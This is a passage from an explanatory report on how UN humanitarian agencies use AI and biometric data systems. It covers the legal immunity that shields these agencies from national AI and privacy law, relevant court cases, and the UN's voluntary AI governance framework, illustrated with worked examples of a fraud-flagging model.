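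Outdated lists also did harm. A later WFP evaluation found that they had excluded some vulnerable people, including the newly displaced. At the end of 2023, WFP paused general food aid in the north again. According to WFP, this time it lacked money and could not agree with the authorities on cutting the number of recipients from 9.5 million to 6.5 million. The pause lasted eight months. In 2025, auditors were still finding inconsistent identity checks and delays in using biometric data, according to WFP (2025).

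Hallam (2026) reports in *Yemen* that WFP began permanently closing its northern operations in January 2026, after a Houthi crackdown. WFP had completed a new targeting and registration exercise by May (WFP, 2026), but it came too late to help people in the north.

### The Red Cross breach

The ICRC, the Red Cross body that works in wars, disclosed in January 2022 that intruders had broken into servers holding data on more than 500,000 people. Many were looking for relatives they had lost touch with through war, disaster or migration, and others were missing or in detention.

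The attackers got in through a known software flaw that the ICRC had not yet patched. No AI decision was involved. The ICRC took the systems offline, which delayed its work reconnecting families, and began informing the people affected. It said soon afterwards that it had seen no sign that anyone had published or traded the data, but it had to assume the attackers had copied it.

For many of these people, even the fact that someone is looking for them is sensitive. A detainee's name or a deserter's new address could be valuable to the people they are hiding from. Encryption and prompt patching reduce the risk of theft, and deleting records that are no longer needed limits the damage if a theft happens. The same applies to the millions of inactive records that auditors found in WFP's SCOPE platform.

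### Five ways to cause harm

These cases went wrong in different ways, so they need different remedies. The table adds SARAH, WHO's health chatbot, as an example of an AI model giving a wrong answer.

| Case | People | Main type of harm | What the software did |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARAH | Unknown | Wrong output | Gave outdated or incomplete health information |
| Kenya | About 40,000 | Correct output misused | Matched citizens to false refugee records |
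| Rohingya | At least 830,000 | Data shared | Stored data that later reached Myanmar |
| Red Cross | More than 500,000 | Data stolen | Stored data that intruders reached |
| Yemen | 850,000 | People refused service | Nothing, because the dispute was over introducing it |

The numbers don't measure how badly people suffered. Most of the Rohingya on the lists may never feel any effect, while some Kenyans have spent their whole adult lives without papers. The types also overlap, since the Kenyan case involved data sharing and ended with the state refusing people services.

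Most of the documented cases concern data and identity records. Few were caused by an AI model's error, and SARAH's known mistakes did not lead to any documented injury. The households placed in the wrong tier in Kakuma and the disputed rankings in Jordan's Takaful programme more closely resemble model errors, but in both cases people wrote the categories and formulas in advance.

More accurate models would therefore have prevented little of this harm. The Kenyans needed a way off the register, which better matching would not have given them. Better software could not have settled the dispute in Sana'a. The Rohingya needed a separate, voluntary procedure for sharing their data.

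### Why model errors are harder to find

The shortage of documented model errors is weak evidence that the models are safe, because some failures are much easier to notice than others. An organization can hardly hide that 850,000 people have stopped receiving food. Kenyan applicants knew what had blocked them because a clerk told them about the match, and one Rohingya man had a receipt, but a family that scores too low for cash gets no such clue.

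In Lebanon, researchers checked the formula used to select Syrian refugees for aid against a spending survey and found that it missed about 27 percent of severely vulnerable households. At that rate, a programme with enough money for all 110,000 families in need would leave out nearly 30,000 of them. Errors on this scale can go unnoticed because each family would see only an ordinary refusal, and journalists would have no incident to report.

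Outsiders can't test most of these systems either. Reporters found SARAH's mistakes by asking it questions, but they can't do that with UNHCR's models for spotting irregular records, which run inside the agency on confidential data. Even a refugee flagged by such a model may know only that a caseworker has more questions.

Public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's database cover all kinds of organizations and rely heavily on news reports, so they mostly contain failures that someone has already noticed. None of the cases above came to light because a UN agency reported its own system's failure in a public register.

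Harm can also take years to appear. Amina Saida was two when her parents moved to Dadaab in 2006. She told IPS that she learned her fingerprints were in the refugee database when she applied for an identity card in 2022. If an AI transcript puts a wrong date into a child's asylum file this year, the error might not matter until she applies for citizenship as an adult. UNHCR's transcription tools and chatbots are so new that a lack of reported harm would be weak evidence that they are safe.

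There may not be many hidden victims, because many of the newer tools are pilots or serve only staff, and careful caseworkers may catch most of the errors. Finding out would require counting the errors, including those that staff correct before anyone complains.

An agency that uses a model to flag records could publish how many people the model flagged, how many lost aid while they waited, and how many flags were wrong. To do this, it would have to record the cause each time. If a caseworker eventually finds Letay and restores the family's cash, the file may show only that payments have resumed. The agency won't learn that the software wrongly matched two different women unless someone records that too.

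## Why do national AI and privacy laws rarely reach these organizations?

If a city welfare office in the EU had stopped Rahel's payments over a false match, she could have demanded her file, complained to a data protection authority and taken the city to court. She has no such options against UNHCR or WFP unless they agree, mainly because of a 1946 treaty.

### What the treaties protect

Article 105 of the UN Charter gives the UN the immunities in each member state that are "necessary for the fulfillment of its purposes". The Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946) turned this into detailed rules, which go further than the word "necessary" might suggest. The ones that matter most for AI and personal data are:

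- **Section 2:** The UN has immunity from "every form of legal process" unless it expressly waives it in a particular case. Even then, nobody can seize its property to enforce a judgment.
- **Section 3:** Its premises are inviolable, and its property is immune from search, confiscation and any other interference by a government, court or parliament.
- **Section 4:** Its archives, and all documents that it owns or holds, are inviolable wherever they are.
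- **Section 29:** The UN must provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for contract disputes and other disputes "of a private law character".

UNHCR and WFP are both part of the UN, so the convention covers them. A privacy regulator can't enter a UNHCR office, copy its proGres database or fine the agency. The convention protects "all documents", which is broad enough to include a database, although the drafters had paper files in mind.

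The inviolability of files also protects Rahel, since the government she fled can't use a court order to get her record. But immunity only prevents forced disclosure. UNHCR had agreed to share the Rohingya data with Bangladesh, so immunity didn't stop Bangladesh from passing it to Myanmar.

The UN mostly decides for itself whether to waive immunity. The Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The convention contains no such duty for the organization's own immunity. The treaty that established the European Space Agency does contain one for the agency, although the agency's council still refused a waiver in the best-known European case, discussed below.

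Section 29 is meant to make up for the missing court, but the convention doesn't define "appropriate" or "private law". Disputes over a supplier's unpaid bill or a road accident clearly qualify as private law, and the package the United Nations debated in 1946 included a resolution on insuring its cars against claims by other people. Rahel's claim is harder to classify. She could argue that UNHCR carelessly treated her mother as a duplicate and cost the family its income, which sounds like an ordinary negligence claim. UNHCR could answer that deciding who gets aid is a public function. She couldn't take that disagreement to the International Court of Justice, which settles disputes about the convention, because individuals can't bring cases there.

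WHO and the other specialized agencies have a parallel treaty, the United Nations' *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the Specialized Agencies* (1947). States accept it separately for each agency. The Netherlands, for example, accepted it for WHO and the civil aviation agency in December 1948 and added others later. According to a 1947 United Nations report, the treaty is modelled on the 1946 text but makes some privileges narrower, and its annexes adapt it to each agency. The World Bank's annex allows some lawsuits in countries where the Bank has an office or has issued bonds.

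Host-state agreements add rules for a particular headquarters or office. They also cover organizations outside both conventions, such as INTERPOL in France. Governments have often modeled these agreements on the two conventions, according to UIA's *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988).

These agreements can require an organization to obey local law without letting local courts enforce it. For example, Germany's agreement with a forerunner of the European Space Agency applied German law to the organization's activities in Germany, subject to its immunities.

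### Why states grant immunity

States grant immunity mainly to stop any one government from controlling an organization that belongs to all of them. In Yemen, the Houthi authorities wanted a local agency to run WFP's biometric register. If WFP had been subject to the courts in Sana'a, the Houthis could have asked a judge for the data instead of negotiating. Immunity also spares an organization from following nearly 200 sets of national rules and stops one country's judges from awarding damages that all the members would have to pay.

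Critics reply that the UN's work has changed far more than its immunity. In 1946, few people outside its staff and suppliers had reason to sue it. Its agencies now keep biometric records on millions of people and decide which families receive food. A government doing the same work would have to answer for it in its own courts. Many states have also narrowed the immunity they give each other, so that people can sue a foreign government over its commercial dealings. Even when a foreign state is immune from a lawsuit abroad, people can still turn to that state's own courts, but an international organization has no courts unless it creates them.

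This criticism is convincing about compensation but less so about access to files. A government that could inspect a refugee database could misuse it. An independent tribunal, however, could award Rahel her lost payments without any government seeing her record. Section 29 allows for such a tribunal, so states could create one without rewriting the treaty.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a UN agency?

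Whether a law's wording covers an organization, whether anyone can enforce the law against it, and whether the organization owes people human-rights duties anyway are three separate questions. The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, shows why the first two need separate answers.

The Act's wording is broad. It defines a provider as any person, public authority, "agency or other body" that develops an AI system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name, according to the European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024). A body that develops a system for its own use in the EU also counts as a provider. The Act also covers users based in the EU, and foreign providers and users if the system's output is used there. WFP has its headquarters in Rome, so the Act's wording could apply to a model that WFP builds and runs there. A model that WFP staff run in Nairobi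 to rank families in Kakuma would probably fall outside the Act.

In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, Article 2(4) of the EU AI Act exempts international organizations that would otherwise fall within its scope, but only when they use AI within international cooperation or agreements "for law enforcement and judicial cooperation" with the EU or its member states. They must also provide adequate safeguards for people's fundamental rights.

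INTERPOL or the International Criminal Court could meet these conditions when working with European police or prosecutors. WFP could not meet them when deciding who gets food, nor could WHO when running a health chatbot. Reading "international cooperation" to mean cooperation of any kind, on the grounds that the words about law enforcement come later in the sentence, would make most of the other conditions pointless. The lawmakers also seem to have expected the Act to cover some international organizations, since otherwise they would not have needed an exception.

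Even so, the strictest rules might not apply to UNHCR. They cover a list of high-risk uses, and many entries are limited to particular users. The police entries, for instance, name law enforcement authorities and EU "institutions, bodies, offices or agencies" (European Union, 2024). The entries on welfare benefits and asylum applications refer to public authorities. If UNHCR doesn't count as a public authority, an AI tool it used on its own behalf to assess asylum seekers in Greece might fall outside rules that would apply to the Greek asylum service.

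Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply to anyone yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as welfare and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

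The rules for listed uses were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). One reason was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Only one was ready by October.

An Italian regulator gains no power over WFP on any of these dates. The AI Act doesn't remove the UN's immunity, and Italy is still bound by the 1946 Convention. WFP could follow the Act voluntarily or accept an inspection, but the regulator could not force it to do either.

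### How the GDPR treats data sent to the UN

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see and correct their data, and protects them from certain decisions made entirely by machines. Its general wording could cover an agency with an office in the EU. But the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, accepts that the law does not override the immunities of international organizations.

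The GDPR has more effect on those who send data to the UN. It treats an international organization much like a foreign country, so a Danish charity that wants to send UNHCR a list of refugees needs one of these legal grounds:

- **An adequacy decision**, in which the European Commission finds that the organization protects data about as well as EU law does. The first for an international organization came in July 2025, for the European Patent Organisation.
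- **Appropriate safeguards**, such as a binding agreement with enforceable rights for the people concerned. The Commission's standard contract is a poor fit for the UN, because the recipient has to accept the authority of a European regulator and courts.
- **An exception for a particular situation**, for example to protect someone's life or for important reasons of public interest. The GDPR's preamble mentions transfers to humanitarian organizations as a possible case.

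If the charity has no valid ground for sending the data, a regulator can fine it and order it to stop. UNHCR would face no fine, but it could lose a source of information. This gives UNHCR a practical reason to offer protections that European partners can accept.

However, the transfer rules apply to companies and public bodies that export data, not to people who give their own data directly to UNHCR. Rahel is doing the latter when she puts her finger on a scanner, even if the scanner is in Greece. The GDPR's indirect pressure is therefore weakest at registration, when UNHCR collects much of its most sensitive information.

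### An AI treaty that the UN can't join

In September 2024, the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature. Parties must keep AI consistent with human rights, make sure someone is accountable for harm and set up independent oversight. Rahel seems to need these protections, but the convention applies to the use of AI by governments and by companies acting for them. Parties must also address the risks from other private users.

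The UN is neither a government nor a private company, and it can't join the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Only the Council's member states, other states that helped write the text, and the EU could sign at the start. After the convention takes effect, only states can be invited to accede. A party could also create a gap by handing its asylum interviews to UNHCR. The government would keep its duties under the convention, but UNHCR would have none.

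The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In late October it was still the only one of 21 signatories to have done so, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU isn't a member state, so the convention still needed all three member-state ratifications.

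| Law | Does its wording cover UN agencies? | Can regulators enforce it against them? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Possibly, for work connected to the EU | Only if the agency consents |
| GDPR | Possibly, for offices in the EU | Only if the agency consents, but they can act against EU senders |
| Council of Europe convention | No | No, and it is not yet in force |

Most refugees live outside Europe, so even perfect enforcement of these European laws would not cover most of the people in proGres. Countries such as Kenya also have data protection laws, but the same immunity applies there.

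### What the courts have decided

Courts have rarely considered AI at international organizations, but they have decided several cases about serious harm. Those outcomes are a good guide to how a judge would treat a false biometric match.

Two British programmers, Waite and Kennedy, had worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt since 1977, on contracts with outside firms. After losing the work in 1990, they sued the agency, arguing that a German law on temporary workers had made them its employees. The German courts dismissed the case because the agency had immunity. The two men then complained that Germany had denied them access to a court.

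In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted that immunity has a legitimate purpose but also asked whether it was proportionate. An important factor was whether the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. The court thought they did, because they could have gone to the agency's independent appeals board or claimed damages from the firms that hired them out. It also warned that states don't escape their human-rights responsibilities by creating an organization and giving it immunity.

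The judgment was unanimous, but the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had split 17 to 15. In a dissent reproduced by Lexploria, one member argued that blocking the claim was out of proportion to the purpose of immunity.

The question about alternatives is the promising part for Rahel, since she has no independent appeals board. Belgium's highest court relied on similar reasoning in 2009, when it upheld a refusal of immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organization whose internal appeals body the judges did not consider independent enough. But that dispute was about a staff member's job, and the organization did not have the UN's treaty immunity.

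In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces overran Srebrenica, a town the UN had declared a safe area, and killed about 8,000 men and boys. In the *Mothers of Srebrenica* case, relatives sued the UN and the Netherlands, whose soldiers had served there as peacekeepers. They argued that the UN should lose its immunity because it had failed to prevent genocide and had given them no other way to bring a claim.

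The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected the relatives' complaint a year later. The European judges recognized that the relatives had no other remedy against the UN, but held that this alone did not make the immunity unlawful. They gave great weight to the Security Council's authorization of the peacekeeping mission under its powers to maintain peace. They reasoned that if national courts could judge such missions, individual states could interfere with them.

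Registering refugees isn't a military operation, so a lawyer could argue that the decision should not extend to a UNHCR database. No European judgment clearly settles this. But the court upheld the UN's immunity after a genocide, even though there was no alternative remedy, so a judge would be very unlikely to set it aside over a few months of missed cash payments.

In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti, downstream from a UN base whose sewage had contaminated a river. The peacekeepers there had come from Nepal, where cholera was circulating. The disease killed nearly 10,000 people and made about 800,000 ill.

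About 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation under Section 29. In 2013 the UN refused to consider their claims because that would involve reviewing political and policy matters. Victims then sued in New York. They argued that states had given the UN immunity in return for its promise to settle disputes, and that the UN could not keep the immunity while breaking the promise.

A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2016. Section 2 makes one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and the judges found nothing in the convention that makes immunity depend on compliance with Section 29. They were probably right about the wording. But their reading lets the UN decide for itself whether a claim qualifies under Section 29, and nobody harmed by a wrong decision can challenge it in court.

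In December 2016, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologized for the UN's role and proposed a $400 million plan to fight cholera and support those affected. The plan depended on voluntary donations, and governments gave only a small part of the money.

The refusal is a bad sign for people who lose aid because of a faulty formula. If the UN can treat sewage leaking from a base as a question of policy, it could say the same about the cut-off score for food rations, which agencies do set as policy. A claim over a typing error or a stolen database would be harder to dismiss on those grounds.

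**Jam v. IFC.** The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local farmers and fishermen, including Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington in 2015. They claimed that the plant had polluted the air and water and that the IFC had failed to enforce the loan's environmental conditions.

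The IFC relied on a 1945 US law that gives international organizations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity then, but Congress has since allowed lawsuits over some of their commercial activities. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled seven to one that the law gives international organizations the immunity foreign governments have today, so the IFC could be sued in some commercial cases.

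The plaintiffs still lost, because the commercial exception covers only claims based on activity with a close enough connection to the United States. The lower courts found that the claim rested mainly on the plant's operation in India, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021. The Supreme Court declined in 2022 to hear the case again. A claim over a refugee database in Kenya could fail for the same reason, even if the organization had no special immunity.

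The UN is still immune after the 2019 ruling, because the ruling interprets only the 1945 law and the UN has separate protection under the 1946 Convention. The convention, which the United States joined in 1970, has no exception for commercial activity. The Supreme Court cited it as an example of how states can give an organization more immunity than the 1945 law does.

Jam matters more for organizations that no such treaty covers in the United States, which never joined the 1947 convention for specialized agencies. In 2022, a federal appeals court let part of a lawsuit by Cuban doctors proceed against the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The doctors said the organization had taken fees for passing on payments under a programme that forced them to work in Brazil. An agency that sold a data service from Washington might therefore face a lawsuit that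 the UN would not.

### Do the organizations owe human-rights duties anyway?

Human-rights treaties mostly bind states, and the UN is not a party to the main ones. But in a 1980 opinion about WHO's office in Egypt, the International Court of Justice said that international organizations must follow the general rules of international law, their own founding documents and the treaties they join. The UN Charter also commits the organization to promoting human rights "without distinction as to race, sex, language, or religion".

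Lawyers disagree about how much follows from this. The case is strongest for basic rules that bind everyone, such as the ban on racial discrimination. If an agency knew that its matching system regularly failed on people with darker skin but kept denying them food because of those failures, it would be hard to argue that international law did not apply. It is less certain that general international law gives Rahel a right to a copy of her score or to a human review within 30 days. Rights that specific usually come from a statute or an internal policy.

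The same court emphasized in 1999 that immunity from legal process is separate from the question of compensation. An organization can therefore owe compensation even when no national court can order it to pay.

Kosovo shows both the value and the limits of duties that no court enforces. The UN governed the territory after the war in 1999 and required its officials there to observe international human rights standards. It later set up a panel of outside experts to hear complaints against its own mission. In 2016, the panel found that the mission had violated the rights of Roma families by leaving them for years in camps contaminated with lead, and recommended compensation. The UN expressed regret and created a trust fund for community projects, but did not pay the families individually.

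The panel's opinions were only advisory, but the families had independent experts examine the evidence and decide whether the UN had done wrong, which the Haitian victims did not. A similar panel could investigate a disputed biometric match without any government gaining access to the database.

### Who can regulators and courts still reach?

The UN's immunity does not generally extend to the companies and charities that work with it. A company in Ireland that processes refugee data for a UN agency has its own duties under the GDPR, such as keeping the data secure, and a firm that sells AI systems in the EU must follow the AI Act. How much a regulator could learn from such a firm would depend partly on the firm's contract with the agency and on whether the UN claimed the files as its own inviolable documents.

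Partner charities are easier for national laws to reach. If a Danish charity collects names for UNHCR and loses the list, the people on it can complain to the Danish regulator. But if the charity records everything correctly and a false match by UNHCR's software stops someone's payments, a complaint against the charity won't restore them.

Governments also remain responsible for what they do with an organization's data. In Kenya, the High Court ordered the government to take cleared citizens off the refugee register, although the Court of Appeal has suspended the order. In the Srebrenica case, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Netherlands was liable for 10 percent of the losses suffered by the relatives of about 350 men who had sheltered in the peacekeepers' compound. The judges estimated that the men would have had a 10 percent chance of surviving if the soldiers had let them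 stay.

These routes work best when a company, charity or government contributed to the harm, and help much less when an agency collected the data, ran the software and made the decision itself.

Like international organizations, EU agencies work across borders, but they don't have this protection from EU law. EU data protection rules bind them, and the European Data Protection Supervisor can investigate them. The Supervisor also enforces the AI Act against EU bodies and can fine them up to €1.5 million. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would amend the data protection law that applies to EU bodies.

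The European Data Protection Supervisor received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 the year before, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). The complaints concerned companies, national authorities and international organizations, and the Supervisor declared most of them inadmissible, probably because it has authority only over EU bodies.

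The difference could matter to an asylum seeker in Greece. The EU Asylum Agency is developing a tool to help identify people's nationality from the way they speak, according to Statewatch's *Cop out*. If the agency used it and got her nationality wrong, she could complain to the Supervisor and, if necessary, go to the EU's courts, but she could do neither if UNHCR made the same mistake with the same tool.

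## What do the UN system's common rules on AI require?

No outside regulator can make UNHCR test a language tool before using it on asylum seekers, so the most important rules are those UN organizations have agreed among themselves. Four texts written between 2018 and 2024 are relevant to the systems described so far. Rahel would have received more under them than she did, including an explanation of why software had linked her mother to another woman's record. But staff do not have to follow these texts until their organization puts them into its own rules.

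### How the organizations agree on a policy

The Secretary-General chairs the Chief Executives Board (CEB), and two committees do most of the preparation for it. The High-level Committee on Programmes covers policy questions such as climate or crime, and the High-level Committee on Management covers money, staff and technology.

The AI ethics principles of 2022 grew out of a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. UNESCO and the Secretariat's technology office led the work of turning it into principles for the UN's own systems, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The programmes committee considered the draft in July 2022 (UN Chief Executives Board, 2022), and the Board endorsed the principles that September.

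Endorsement is a political commitment by the heads of the organizations and is not legally binding. The UN Chief Executives Board's *Annual overview report of the United Nations System Chief Executives Board* (2026) describes the Board as a coordinating body. WHO's head answers to WHO's member states, and a UNHCR caseworker follows UNHCR's instructions. Before a principle can affect Rahel's file, UNHCR has to write it into an instruction, assign someone to carry it out and fund the work.

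Member states differ on common rules. In 2025, one delegation told the UN Committee for Programme and Coordination, a committee of member states, that system-wide approaches should not be imposed on an organization without the consent of its governing body (*Draft report*, 2025). Another delegation at the same meeting praised the model policy on AI as an important opportunity.

### Data, ethics and human rights

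The oldest of the four texts is about personal data. The management committee adopted it in October 2018, and it applies to personal data "contained in any form, and processed in any manner", according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Personal Data Protection and Privacy*. It is therefore broader than a policy on AI. It covers the formula that scored Rahel's household, whether or not a regression counts as AI, and would also cover a paper list of names.

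Under the UN Chief Executives Board's *Principles on Personal Data Protection and Privacy*, an organization should tell people how it processes their data and how to ask for access, correction or deletion. But a request must not frustrate the purpose of the processing. UNHCR could use this condition to withhold the reasons for a fraud flag, on the grounds that they would teach others how to avoid being flagged. The condition makes some sense for a live investigation, but it would be a poor reason to refuse to show Letay the record that the software confused with hers, at least with the other woman's name removed.

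An organization may also pass data to a third party if it "satisfies itself" that the recipient will protect the data appropriately. In the Rohingya case, this would have left UNHCR to judge whether its own data-sharing with Bangladesh was safe.

Most of the ten AI principles of 2022 are so general that hardly anyone could object to them. They begin with "do no harm" and end with "inclusion and participation". Two of them contain much more demanding passages:

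- Under the principle on transparency, organizations should tell people when AI informs a decision that affects their benefits, and give them access to the reasons.
- Under the principle on human oversight, decisions that affect people's fundamental rights require human intervention.

The word "informs" means that the first duty applies even when a caseworker makes the final decision. If a flag led the caseworker to open the file, the agency should tell Rahel about the flag. On a broad reading, it should also tell her that software transcribed her status interview, since the officer relied on that transcript.

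No person decided to stop the payments to Rahel's family. That breaks the second rule if losing the money for food affects a fundamental right, as it almost certainly does. The remedy is less clear, because "human intervention" could mean very different amounts of work. With the invented error rates used earlier, a fraud model flags 5,850 of 100,000 records. Staff could click through those in about 490 hours at five minutes each, while an hour's conversation with each family would take 5,850 hours, or more than three full-time jobs for a year. Both could count as human intervention, but staff are likely to learn why a record looks odd only if they talk to the family.

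The third text, from 2024, is the Secretary-General's guidance on human rights due diligence for digital technology. UNHCR's *Human rights due diligence* describes due diligence as a process for identifying, preventing, reducing and accounting for harm to human rights. The UN's human rights office, OHCHR, wrote the guidance after the Secretary-General asked for it in his plan for digital cooperation, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Technology and human rights due diligence at the UN* (2023). His request specifically mentioned impact assessments and engagement with civil society.

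OHCHR's *Human Rights Due Diligence for Digital Technology Use* (2025) reproduces the guidance, which covers a technology from conception to disposal, including its purchase and any sharing with others. For the Rohingya registration, such a review would have started before anyone took fingerprints, and an obvious question would have been what Myanmar might do with them. Digital Watch's *Technology and Human Rights Due Diligence at the UN* (2023), a summary of a conference session, reports that the UN used this kind of reasoning when it considered a contact-tracing system during the COVID-19 pandemic. It also describes the guidance as non-binding.

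### The model policy, applied to a fraud flag

Principles don't give officials practical instructions for their daily work, so the Board's two committees set up a task force in October 2023. The UN Chief Executives Board (2024) gave it the job of describing ways to "evaluate, direct, and monitor" the use of AI. The aim was an "operational" text that organizations could use, according to Razali and Eales's *HLCM Task Force on the use of AI in the UN System*. They wrote this update for a federation of UN staff associations, which had a representative in the drafting group.

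The management committee adopted the result in October 2024 as a *Framework for a Model Policy* on using AI responsibly. Kelly Clements, the committee's vice-chair and UNHCR's deputy head, opened the discussion. According to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Management at its forty-eighth session* (2024), members discussed at some length how AI would affect staff jobs. The record of that discussion doesn't mention refugees or other aid recipients.

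UNHCR's models for finding irregular records are a good test of the policy. The hypothetical tool described earlier would wrongly flag 4,950 of 99,000 honest records.

**Assessing the impact.** The work starts with an impact assessment, which for this tool should cover who is likely to be falsely flagged and what happens to them next. Several committee members wanted such reviews to look at risks for particular groups as well as general ones. An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose that 20,000 of the 99,000 honest records belong to households headed by women, and that the tool flags 10 percent of those, or 2,000. With an overall false-flag rate of 5 percent, the other 79,000 honest records account for 2,950 false flags, a rate of 3.7 percent. The tool then wrongly flags households headed by women almost three times as often as other households.

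**Choosing a risk level.** The organization then puts the system in one of four levels, from low to very high, and each level comes with its own guidelines on reducing and monitoring the risk. The same software could plausibly end up in any of them, depending on what staff do with a flag:

| What staff do with a flag | Plausible level |
|---|---|
| Count flags to find offices with careless data entry | Low |
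| Ask the family one more question while aid continues | Medium |
| Stop payments until someone has interviewed the family | High |
| Use the flag in a decision about resettlement | Very high |

UNHCR says it uses its models on registration, aid and resettlement data, so "high" seems the lowest level that fits. A person checks every flag, but that would support a "medium" rating only if the check happens before the family loses anything and staff follow the procedure. WFP's auditors found that programme staff could switch off SCOPE's controls when these got in their way, so it would be safer to rate the tool as if the human check might fail.

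Organizations can also judge likelihood in different ways. A false flag is unlikely for any one honest family, at 1 in 20, but across 99,000 honest records, thousands of false flags are practically certain. An assessor who considers a typical refugee could therefore give the tool a lower risk rating than one who considers the whole camp, even if both have their facts right.

The system must have a risk owner, a named person responsible for its risks. The choice of person could change how the tool works in practice. The head of an anti-fraud unit will mostly hear about false records that the tool missed, while a head of registration will meet the families who came to complain. The policy would help Rahel more if the risk owner also had the authority to keep payments going during a check.

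The testers must be independent of the developers, which is a sensible rule because people tend to miss faults in their own work. The rule doesn't require them to be independent of UNHCR, so colleagues from another department could do the testing.

The testers would also need enough data. If 1 percent of all records are false, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 990 honest records and only about ten false ones. The honest records would be enough to measure the false-flag rate to within about one and a half percentage points. But if the tool caught nine of the ten false records, the testers couldn't tell whether its true catch rate was 90 percent or 70 percent. Since the tool's purpose is to find fraud, they would have to check several thousand records to justify the claim that it does this well.

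The organization lists the tool in an internal inventory of its AI systems. This helps managers, who can't review a system they don't know about. Because the inventory is internal, it doesn't help people outside the organization, such as refugees or journalists.

The organization has to review the system at least every 24 months. That is a long time for a tool of this type, which would wrongly flag about 119,000 honest records between reviews if it checked 100,000 a month. The wording allows more frequent reviews, and a high-risk system should have them, particularly after a new wave of arrivals whose families differ from those in the training data.

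**Complaints and suspension.** The policy also provides for complaints and for suspending a system. Complaints depend on the 2022 principle about informing people, since Rahel can't complain about a flag she hasn't been told about. Suspension requires someone to have decided in advance what would justify it. If fraud became rarer and the share of correct flags in the example fell from 15 percent to 5 percent, the software would still be working as before, and its owner might see no reason to stop it. An organization could fix this by setting a limit in its own policy, such as suspending the tool when fewer than 20 percent of flags prove correct. The tool in the example is already below that limit.

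Turning off the tool also doesn't restore payments that have already stopped. For that, staff would have to go back through the flagged families.

### What the model policy leaves out

Organizations do not have to follow any of this, because the model policy states that its use "is not mandatory". The committee's report is a little confusing on this point. Its summary describes the framework as "providing minimum standards, such as mandatory risk assessments", but its account of the discussion calls it "a non-mandatory guide" that organizations could use when writing their own policies. The two statements are compatible if the assessments become mandatory only for an organization that adopts that part. UNHCR, for example, could adopt most of the framework, leave out the independent testers and still describe its policy as based on the UN model. Organizations vary a good deal in what they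 have adopted.

The model policy also excludes outside parties' use of tools that the UN built for them. If UNHCR built the fraud model for a government's refugee department, the policy would not cover the department's use of it to stop a family's aid. This gap is serious because governments often take over registration, as Kenya's did in 2016. The human rights guidance partly fills the gap because it covers sharing a technology as well as using it, so UNHCR would be expected to consider the government's likely use before handing over the model. After the handover, though, neither text gives the family a way to get UNHCR to intervene.

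### Two years without a revision

When the management committee adopted the framework, it noted that the text should allow for regular updates to keep pace with AI. The task force that wrote the framework had finished its mandate and closed. A year later, in October 2025, the programmes committee also ended the working group behind the 2022 principles, because the committee's subsidiary groups are temporary. According to the UN Chief Executives Board (2026), members strongly supported turning the working group into an independent body, but its terms of reference still had to be worked out.

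The UN Chief Executives Board's *Artificial intelligence* page lists meetings up to May 2026 but no revised version of the framework. The framework sets a 24-month review standard for AI systems, and if the same standard applied to the framework itself, its review would have been due in October 2026.

The best recent evidence on how well the organizations govern their use of AI comes from a survey of 23 of them, which the Boston Consulting Group presented to the UN system's technology chiefs in Valencia in May 2026. Investment in AI was rising fast, but many organizations lacked mature governance, clear accountability and consistent oversight, according to the UN Chief Executives Board's *Session Report* (2026). The report doesn't give the number of organizations with these weaknesses, or the number that had adopted the model policy. It treats weak oversight mainly as an obstacle to using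 AI more widely, so it doesn't show whether people have lost aid because of it.

A quick poll on the security risks of Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic, also found that many agencies thought their existing AI and cybersecurity policies only partly dealt with the risks to data, accountability and oversight.

The technology chiefs recommended a shared "AI baseline" covering governance, security and responsible use, with common criteria that a system would have to meet before an organization expanded it. In May the baseline was still a plan, and the first step was to agree on a method. Their recommendation came 19 months after the model policy, which suggests that the policy had not become a shared baseline.

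### Should the rules be compulsory?

The usual defence of voluntary rules is that the organizations do very different work. A translation tool for public meetings doesn't need the same checks as a model that flags refugees, and a small agency may not have anyone who could test a model independently of its developer. Another argument is that binding rules would give each organization a reason to weaken the parts it found inconvenient, and the resulting text might be shorter and vaguer than the current one.

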